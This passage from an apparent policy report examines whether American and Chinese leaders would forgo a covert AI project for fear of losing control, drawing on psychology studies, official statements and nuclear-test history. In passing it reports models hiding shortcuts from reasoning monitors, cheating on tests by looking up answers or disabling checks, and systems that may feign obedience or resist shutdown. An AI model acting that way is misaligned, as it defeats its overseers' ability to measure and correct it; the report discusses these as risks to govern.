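Overconfidence may also make people more aggressive. In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues published an experiment in which about 200 volunteers played a computer war game. Each led an imaginary country in a dispute with another player over newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, the volunteers predicted how they would rank. The men, but not the women, overestimated their rank, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

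In a follow-up, *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) found weaker support. They asked 130 men, mostly students, how they would handle three international crises as president of the United States. Those who chose more aggressive policies were more confident of success, but the correlation was only 0.19, and in one crisis there was no clear relationship. The researchers also could not show that anyone was overconfident, because nobody can know how often a policy would succeed in an imaginary crisis.

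Both experiments concern the chance of winning, which matters less here than the chance of keeping control. In the worked example, if the leaders think an undetected project has an 80 percent chance of reaching its goal when the true chance is 50 percent, their break-even risk rises only from 5.5 to 6.8 percent.

### Optimism and the sense of control

Two psychological findings seem to bear directly on whether people underestimate dangers to themselves. In 1980 Neil Weinstein reported that students thought misfortunes were less likely to happen to them than to their classmates, a pattern he called unrealistic optimism. Hundreds of later studies found the same pattern, usually by asking people to compare their own risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). If the average answer is below zero, the group as a whole seems too optimistic.

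*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) explains why this method can find optimism where none exists. Suppose 6 percent of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future. The 6 percent answer +3, and the others, who are in no danger, answer −1. The average is −0.76, although nobody has made a mistake. In five studies that controlled for such distortions, Harris and colleagues found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, which suggests that leaders might overestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

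The distortion arises because most people really are safer than average when a misfortune is rare. But if two rival states each believe their own project is safer than the other's, at least one of them is wrong.

The second finding is the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence events that depend on chance. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others received one at random. When Langer's team later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96.

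The people who chose their own ticket may simply have liked the player on it, or feared regret if they sold a winner. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and concluded that choosing does not make people feel more likely to win. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last experiment with 3,064 people. Each participant saw three boxes that were equally likely to hold a dollar. About 22 percent gave the boxes unequal odds, both among those who chose their own box and among those who did not.

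A different experiment is more relevant to AI because it varied how much control people really had. Collins's *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes work by Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore, in which people clicked a mouse to change the color of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0 or 15 percent of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85 percent of the time. If developers behave like this, they will overestimate their control of an AI system mainly when their control is poor, which is when the mistake is most dangerous. The comparison is limited, because a mouse click gives immediate feedback, while a misaligned system might obey every order until it no longer had to.

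These experiments indicate that officials are often too sure of their judgments, but psychologists have not shown that people generally believe disasters will spare them. The case for a gap between real and perceived risk therefore has to rest mostly on how governments work.

### What leaders hear

Leaders who oversee a covert project depend on reports from the people who run it, who have reasons to want it to continue. Closing it would end work they have staked their careers on and might leave them to take the blame for a treaty violation.

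A manager can make a project look safer than it is without lying. He can choose tests the system will probably pass, or describe a failure as a fault his team has since fixed. He can leave a warning out of a summary because the engineer who raised it was unsure. If officials at each level do a little of this, the leader may receive a much more reassuring account than the engineers would give.

Open programs have the same problem, including the space shuttle program, which Congress and the press could examine. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two of the 135 missions the shuttles eventually flew ended in disaster, a rate more than a thousand times the managers' figure.

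In a covert project, a leader has fewer ways to discover such an error. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, received a selective official account of the Soviet biological weapons program and had no newspaper investigation to check it against. Discussion among the few people who know about a project may not help much either. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfidence in war, suggests that individual biases grow stronger in groups, organizations and states.

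An example made up for this report shows how even a leader who reasons carefully can be misled when managers filter out warnings. Suppose he starts with a 40 percent estimate that the system is unsafe, and the engineers will send a warning only if it is. Warnings go through three levels of management, each of which passes on 70 percent of them, so about 34 percent reach him. If he hears nothing, he should lower his estimate to about 30 percent. If he wrongly believes that 90 percent of warnings reach him, he will lower it to about 6 percent.

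The AI system's own behavior may also limit what leaders learn about it. Google accidentally penalized its model's written reasoning, which made open discussion of shortcuts rarer, while hidden shortcuts became more common. A manager could have truthfully reported the first result and left superiors unaware of the second.

### The rival's AI and one's own

Leaders may accept that advanced AI is dangerous but think the danger lies mainly in a rival's version. Such claims are common in American writing about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that such fears lead officials to believe that every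 month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

These texts are mostly about what China would do with powerful AI, and only a little about whether China could control it. A reader could agree with them and still think that an American system would be as likely to escape as a Chinese one. Sometimes people are also confident that their own side could control AI. President Trump said that reining in AI would take only a smart president, according to a September 2026 New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite.

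Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that controlling superintelligence will be difficult but possible, and that a large lead over China would make it easier. The series of essays, published in June 2024, has reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety if its systems became dangerous, while a country two months ahead would have no time to do so. On this view, a country should build its lead quickly so that it can slow down when safety requires it.

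More time does help, since a state that expected to stay undiscovered for longer accepted a much lower risk in the earlier model of a hidden project. But Aschenbrenner's argument works only if the rival would be racing anyway, because when both sides keep an agreement, each has time for safety work without being ahead. Breaking the agreement to gain time makes sense only if a state thinks its rival is cheating or about to leave.

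The argument also assumes that the leading country would slow down. Some evidence against this comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games run between 2020 and 2024. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay. Safety concerns never led a team to delay.

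Teams playing companies often told governments how much safety mattered while neglecting it in their own research. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not.

Ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation, because at least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge of the field. The rules are a better explanation, because teams were trying to win and a player who ended the world in the game suffered no real harm. The findings also depend on the memories of three facilitators who helped design the exercise and completed record forms for only 17 of the games. The findings show that people who understand the risk can still persuade themselves to take it, but not how often real leaders would.

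Most players in the games came from the United States and Europe, yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. They portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. Players may have portrayed China this way because whoever played China had to think of its AI as their own. It may also be because many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so, and were less inclined than most people to see the problem as a contest between nations.

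### How racing comes to look like a safety measure

If leaders trust their own system more, they may conclude that racing would reduce the danger. Suppose they put the risk of losing control at 10 percent for their own project and 40 percent for the rival's. They think the rival has a 50 percent chance of building the system if they hold back, and that finishing first would stop the rival from doing so. They would then estimate the overall risk of loss of control at 20 percent if they hold back and only 10 percent if they build.

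If both projects in fact have a 30 percent risk, holding back carries a 15 percent risk and building carries 30 percent. The leaders would then be wrong to believe that building halves the risk.

In this example, building looks safer to the leaders if the rival is more than 25 percent likely to build. That threshold is their estimate of the risk from their own project divided by their estimate of the risk from the rival's. If they thought the two projects were equally dangerous, building could never reduce the risk, even if they were certain that the rival would build.

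General warnings about AI may therefore fail to restrain a government, or even encourage it to race. If a warning doubles both of the leaders' estimates, to 20 and 80 percent, building still looks half as dangerous as holding back, and the difference between those two dangers grows from 10 to 20 percentage points. To restrain them, a warning has to change what leaders believe about their own project.

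### The most optimistic state decides

Even if governments judge the risk correctly on average, a state that goes ahead is likely to have underestimated it. Any state can act alone, so whether anyone goes ahead depends on the most optimistic state, however many others stay out. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse.

In this example, which is original to this report, the true risk of losing control is 40 percent, and a state goes ahead if it estimates the risk at below 25 percent. The errors in the states' estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A state whose estimates are right on average has a 16 percent chance of going ahead, because its estimate must be at least one standard deviation too low. The table gives the chance that at least one state goes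 ahead. In the last column, every state also underestimates its own risk by 15 points on average.

| States able to build | Right on average | 15 points too low on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 75% |
| 5 | 58% | 97% |

In the middle column, the states that go ahead estimate the risk at about 17 percent on average, less than half the true figure. An observer who looked only at these states would conclude that governments are reckless, although most governments in the example stay out.

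If five states whose risk estimates were right on average pooled them and acted on the result, the chance of going ahead would fall from 58 percent to about 1 percent. But a state cannot ask others to check its estimate for a project it is hiding from them. Pooling would also not correct a bias that all the states shared. If every estimate tended to be 15 points too low, the average would still fall below the threshold half the time.

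Governments read much of the same published research, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If they do, the example exaggerates how much the number of states matters. If their errors were identical, the chance that at least one of five states would go ahead would be no higher than the chance for a single state. Very few states could run such a project, so the first two rows are the most realistic.

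### Why some leaders might be more cautious

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when several people have to agree. Suppose a government goes ahead only if its leader and an independent reviewer both put the risk below 25 percent. If their estimates are right on average, the chance of approval is 2.5 percent, compared with 16 percent if the leader decides alone. With the 15-point bias, it is 25 percent instead of 50. A cautious official with a veto can therefore matter more than a large improvement in everyone's judgment, as long as the official really is independent and the leader does not replace him.

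Brief training may also improve officials' judgment. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence. Nobody knows whether the effect would hold in real decisions, when officials' careers and reputations are at stake.

A leader who distrusts his own engineers can correct for filtered reports. If he knows how few warnings reach him, he will not be very reassured when he hears none. He might also send inspectors who answer only to him, much as Admiral Rickover did in the US Navy's reactor program. But distrust helps only if he doubts the engineers' reassurances. If he instead suspects them of exaggerating dangers to get more time or money, he will dismiss the warnings that do arrive.

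Some regimes fear any power they do not command, and they may take losing control of AI more seriously than a survey of Western officials would suggest. Rulers who worry about coups often divide their armed forces and restrict how officers train and communicate, even though this makes the army worse at fighting. Such rulers can see the danger in a very capable AI system that might stop obeying them without any theory of AI.

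A leader may misjudge where the danger lies. If he worries mainly that the project's staff will turn the system against him, he will want fewer people to have access to it, and fewer will then be able to warn him that the system itself is the problem. Fear of an outside enemy can also overcome a leader's caution about his own people. Saddam Hussein kept tight control over his officers for much of the Iran-Iraq war, but gave his best units more freedom to train and fight after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986.

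## What the American and Chinese governments believe about loss of control

The United States and China are the states best placed to run a covert AI project, so the argument for restraint depends heavily on what their leaders think of the danger of losing control. Outsiders don't have access to either government's private discussions, so they have to infer its views from its speeches, documents, budgets and decisions, though a government may have motives for all of these that are unrelated to that danger.

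### Grading the evidence

Evidence that a government takes loss of control seriously is strong if a government that didn't would be much less likely to produce it.

| Evidence, from weak to strong | Why it may not show belief in the danger |
|---|---|
| Speeches and remarks | They cost almost nothing, and speakers adapt them to the audience. |
| Official documents | Several agencies usually have to agree on the wording, but many such documents bind nobody. |
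| Money and staff | Spending takes funds from other uses, but a small budget may only be meant to quiet critics. |
| Costly steps | A government rarely delays its own AI or gives up sales without a reason, but it may have a different danger in mind. |

A made-up example shows how much the grades differ. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government takes loss of control seriously. The government's leader has a 90 percent chance of calling for human control of AI if it does, and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't. Hearing such a speech should raise the observer's estimate only to 39 percent. Now suppose the government has a 30 percent chance of halting one of its own projects if it takes the danger seriously, and a 3 percent chance if it doesn't. Starting again from 30 percent, seeing a halt should raise the estimate to 81 percent. Seeing no halt should lower it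 only to 24 percent, because a government that fears its rival may keep building despite the danger.

Fear of losing control of AI would lead a state to give up a covert project only if that fear extended to the state's own projects.

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union, agreeing that AI could pose substantial risks if it did not follow human intentions. The declaration required nothing of them, and the American administration that signed it left office 14 months later.

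### Britain as a comparison

Britain has gone further than speeches and declarations by funding tests and research. In 2023 it gave an initial £100 million to a task force that became the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute has built tests of whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, one step a system might take to escape its developers. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, and by early 2026 governments, companies and charities had increased the fund to £27 million.

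This spending is good evidence that British officials take loss of control seriously, since it was directed at that problem in particular. It does not show that Britain would give up a decisive advantage to avoid the danger, because the British government has no project that could win one, and studying the risk costs it only money.

### The United States: what the president and his advisers say

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He called the dire warnings exaggerated and said "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). In the same days, he said that a smart president is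 all the country needs (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

The last remark does not quite fit the others, because a smart president would hardly be necessary if the warnings were exaggerated. Trump may think AI is dangerous but that he could manage it, or he may have been boasting.

Trump's tone had softened by November. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The next day, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that remark and quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may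 be too super".

Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" is weak evidence of what he believes about loss of control, because he now uses it for AI in general. He renamed AI "superintelligence" at the United Nations in September, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). The White House then announced that he and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two leaders talked about superintelligence in Shenzhen without discussing a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

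Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives the clearest account of the guardrails. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This addresses the danger that commanders will hand decisions to a machine, but it would not stop either country from training a system that might escape human control. Both militaries also have their own good reasons to keep officers in command, so they give up little by agreeing.

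Trump's advisers have been more explicit about their reasons. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance did not deny the danger, but replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. His reasoning resembles that of the leaders in the earlier example, who build because they expect their rival to build. His answer does not show what he would do if he were confident that China was holding back.

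David Sacks, another adviser, has doubted the danger itself. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. The prediction had been that one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, he argued, but the leading models were performing at similar levels. In November 2026 Amodei proposed outside testing of frontier AI, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let leading companies shape the rules to their own advantage. That charge could be true even if the danger were real, so the 2025 post is better evidence of what Sacks thinks about the risk.

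All these statements, including the denials, are weak evidence of what the governments believe. Trump opposes regulation, and publicly admitting that American companies might lose control of their systems would help the people who support it. He therefore has a reason to play down the risk whatever he believes.

### The United States: documents, staff and chips

The White House's main AI policy statement, *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. Much of it is about building data centers faster, cutting regulations and increasing exports. But it acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. It recommends that DARPA, the military's research agency, lead a program on understanding how AI systems work internally and keeping them under control.

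That recommendation is the best documentary evidence that the administration sees a problem with American AI as well as Chinese AI. But the plan presents unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake, which is a narrower concern than the argument for restraint. An official could accept this reasoning and still conclude that the United States should solve the problem while building as fast as possible.

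The US government's AI testing body has partly moved away from loss of control. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new instructions emphasized risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with flaws in foreign AI. One of its first large reports, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than American ones.

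Technical staff at CAISI, a government laboratory, have nonetheless seen models cheat in tests. In December 2025 they described some models that looked up the answers to hacking challenges online and others that passed programming tests by disabling the checks. This is the same behavior as in the earlier example of a model that rewrites its tests. The staff treated it mainly as a threat to the accuracy of their measurements.

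Spending also suggests that AI safety is a low priority for the American government. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million in 2024, much less than Britain spends. Rendall and colleagues add that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all federal employees still on probation, which meant dismissing most of those who worked on AI, including AI safety. The cuts suggest that nobody with enough influence thought safety work important enough to protect. They do not show hostility to that work, because they applied to recent hires in general.

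Members of Congress disagree about loss of control. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced. Three months later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to submit advanced AI to federal testing before deployment. The bill explicitly mentions loss of control and includes systems that resist oversight or shutdown. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission created by Congress to study China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence.

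An enacted law is better evidence of the government's views than a bill, which a single senator can introduce. In December 2025 Congress passed a defense act that ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any existing system. The committee must consider how to keep such systems under human oversight and study what adversaries are building.

American intelligence agencies have publicly discussed AI mostly as a contest. Their 2025 *Annual Threat Assessment* concluded that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies' job is to study foreign threats, so their silence about American companies losing control of AI is weak evidence of what they believe about that risk.

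The administration's costliest decisions have concerned chips, and they support different conclusions about what it believes. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defends that decision on the mistaken grounds that AI progress had plateaued. But the decision did depend on the condition in the title, because a government that expected superintelligence soon, and feared losing either the race or control, would hardly have let its rival buy the means to build it.

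In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and limited Chinese access to chips in foreign data centers. This will cost American companies sales, so it is strong evidence that the government fears something. Explaining that fear, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump opposes any comparable limit on American developers.

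The president and his closest advisers probably do not think the risk of losing control of an American project is high enough to stop one. Some officials, legislators and government scientists take the risk seriously, but a president could approve a covert project without consulting most of them. In the worked example with a harm ratio of 10, American leaders would prefer to comply only if they put the risk above about 5.5 percent. Neither Trump nor his advisers have published an estimate, but their remarks suggest they would put it lower.

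The clearest evidence against this conclusion would be a decision to delay or cancel a government AI system because it had failed a test of control, especially if the delay gave China time to catch up. A rule that let federal testers stop a training run would be nearly as strong evidence, provided that they used it. If the "joint guardrails" turned out to limit what each country may build, that would also suggest that the American government believes it could lose control of AI, though it would mainly suggest that it believes China would comply.

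### China: speeches and the meaning of control

Xi Jinping's public position is almost the reverse of Trump's. Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" at the White House in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, he asked both countries to address AI's security risks together, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Trump rejected global AI rules on the same trip.

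Xi said these things to foreigners, and they serve China's interests whether or not he is afraid. They make China look more responsible than the United States and might slow the United States, which is ahead. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, a limit on the most advanced AI would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones.

The word "control" is ambiguous too. Chinese officials often ask for "controllable" (*kekong*) technology, and they may mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for it, or that the Communist Party can govern how people use it. The word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. A call for safe and controllable AI could come from an official who has never considered that an AI system might have goals of its own.

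Xi's statements to his own officials are better evidence, since the officials are expected to act on them. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. He devoted much of the same speech to making China self-reliant in chips and software. At Shenzhen he was still promoting faster adoption, and IANS quotes him calling the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

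### China: documents, the *Qiushi* essay and money

Chinese technical documents are much less ambiguous than Xi's speeches. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024, a national standards committee warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from human beings. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The committee works under the agency that regulates China's internet, and it wrote the framework for Chinese developers, among others. The framework is therefore the best evidence that part of the Chinese state believes the danger applies to China's own AI. But it is advice that companies can ignore without penalty.

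China may be turning some of this advice into rules. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The standards could require developers to show that they can shut a system down, or they could deal mostly with fraud, privacy and forbidden speech, as many Chinese AI rules already do.

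Two weeks later, on November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of global AI governance. The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

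Sheehan was judging how prominent the warning was, and its prominence is a reason to take it seriously. Party officials read *Qiushi*, the party's main journal, to learn which ideas are acceptable, so an idea that appears there has already gained some acceptance. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws on Sheehan's work to argue that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi, and that debates among intellectuals help to inspire and shape it.

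There are several reasons to read the essay cautiously. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. It does not call for slowing down. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, like "a burst of intelligence", so some readers may have found the passage less alarming than its English translation. The essay was about global governance and appeared three days before Xi met Trump. Its purpose may have been to prepare officials for a diplomatic position more than to warn them about Chinese laboratories.

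It had a precedent, however. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* included an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that people might not be able to understand or control superintelligence and that safety should come first. The newspaper, which the party publishes in English, added that the views were not necessarily its own. *Qiushi* is a better guide than China Daily to what officials hear, because its main readers are party members.

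There is little evidence of how much money and staff China devotes to work on loss of control. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. It has not published a budget for this work, so China may be spending more than outsiders can see.

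China has shown that it will restrain its own AI companies when it considers a danger serious. Since 2023 it has required them to register public chatbots and similar services with the authorities, who check whether the services produce forbidden content. Because this delays products and costs companies money, it is strong evidence that the party fears AI that produces such content. If China similarly required models to be tested for deception or resistance to shutdown, and the authorities could block any that failed, that would be equally strong evidence that the party fears losing control of AI.

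### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

If a government has no plan to build superintelligence, its caution about the technology is weak evidence that the risk of losing control deters it. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors believe the story and others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

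Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They find that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and less control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which they compare with earlier interest groups that had inside information and a reason to exaggerate foreign threats.

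Chinese policy gives this view some support. The government's "AI Plus" initiative, announced in August 2025, sets targets for AI use by people and businesses, such as 70 percent adoption of certain devices and software by 2027. In his introduction to the English translation of *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by the Chinese political economist Di, the editor contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence with Beijing's preference for practical uses. He still thinks Xi has a "messianic" faith in AI, but it is a faith that AI can solve China's economic and social problems.

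Chip purchases are harder to fake than policy statements. Bessent reports a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. A state that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably buy every chip it could get. Buying few makes sense if Chinese leaders expect a long competition in which dependence on American suppliers is the greater danger. Chinese buyers earlier smuggled in very large numbers of chips, but they may have been companies seeking profit rather than a government seeking dominance.

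Critics of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view can point to the ambitions of Chinese companies. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that Alibaba publicly embraced superintelligence as a goal, which challenged the common belief that China cares only about applications. A year later, jacquesthibs found Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

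There are also signs of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues find lacking. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. That December, Reuters reported that a secret, state-directed program in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. People involved compared the program to the Manhattan Project. China can evidently run a large hidden project when it considers a technology vital, though this project was meant to end China's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines.

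The two sides are partly arguing about different things. China is clearly competing with the United States in AI, and some of its companies want to build the most capable systems possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that this differs from a state project to gain permanent dominance through superintelligence, and there is little public evidence of such a project. But a government would hide one, so the shortage of public evidence is a better reason to think that Chinese leaders have not organized the whole economy around superintelligence than to rule out a smaller secret effort.

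If China is not racing, fear of losing control may not be the reason. An opinion piece in The Western Journal argued that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence at all. That goes too far for China, given the *Qiushi* essay, but leaders who doubted that superintelligence was near would see neither a large prize to race for nor a large danger of losing control. If they became convinced that an intelligence explosion was possible, they would be more tempted to race and also more afraid of losing control.

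### What Chinese leaders probably believe

The Chinese state recognizes loss of control as a category of risk. It discusses the risk in technical guidance for Chinese developers and in the party's own journal, so the message is not meant only for foreigners. It is much less certain whether Xi himself thinks a Chinese system could escape. His words could reflect a fear of machines that disobey, but they could also reflect a fear of foreign suppliers, disobedient companies or unrest. Some people doubt that China is frightened enough, including the economist Noah Smith, whose *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) calls in its subtitle for making China "properly scared".

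Chinese leaders probably take the danger of losing control of AI more seriously than Trump does, but nothing so far shows that they would give up a decisive advantage because of it. They have not yet faced that choice. China is behind and may not be trying to build superintelligence, so its leaders can warn about the danger without losing anything.

The case for Chinese restraint would be stronger if China accepted a setback in AI for the sake of safety. For example, regulators might block a leading Chinese model because it resisted shutdown, or the government might hold back a system that would have put China ahead. A published speech in which Xi told officials that China's own AI could escape human control would also be stronger evidence than the *Qiushi* essay, because officials could not dismiss it as one journal's opinion. The case would be weaker if the government merged China's leading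 laboratories into a closed military program, or if its new safety standards covered speech and fraud but ignored systems that deceive their developers.

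## How states acted when a weapon also endangered its owner

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet had to choose between a decisive lead in AI and the risk of losing control of it. But states have made decisions about other weapons that could harm the country that built or used them. If those decisions were similar enough to the choice about AI, they are better evidence of how governments behave than speeches about AI.

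The clearest case of restraint would be one in which leaders gave up a weapon they believed put their own country at serious risk, even though they expected a large advantage from it.

### Trinity and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb made the air around it hot enough for fusion, the energy released might heat the next layer enough to fuse too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said he had calculated that the reaction was "incredibly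 unlikely" and had soon persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer. He said Emil Konopinski later did more detailed calculations.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument that a bomb would not set the air on fire in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Trinity. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion heats each new region faster than the region loses energy as radiation. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value. They assumed, for example, that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Even then, the energy losses were always larger than the gains. The margin was smallest at extreme temperatures, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that much. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental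 support.

Compton's limit of three in a million, which implied a harm ratio of about 330,000, is much less certain than it looks. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million.) Bethe replied in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations. Bethe's objection fits the 1946 report, which compares energy gained with energy lost and does not give a probability.

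Scientists settled the question among themselves, and there is apparently no record that they put it to the president. Hitler did hear of a similar worry. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea. But according to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for largely practical reasons.

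The Americans worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, so they calculated the risk and concluded that there was almost no danger. Their decision to go ahead with the Trinity test therefore does not show whether they would have stopped if the risk had been 5 percent. The physicists could work out the worst case from laws they understood well. AI developers cannot make a similar calculation, because nobody knows how to calculate the worst that a misaligned system could do.

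### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, weapons designers at the same laboratory badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, called Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the expected yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The usual explanation is that the designers expected lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, to contribute little, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. The government still keeps the exact reason secret.

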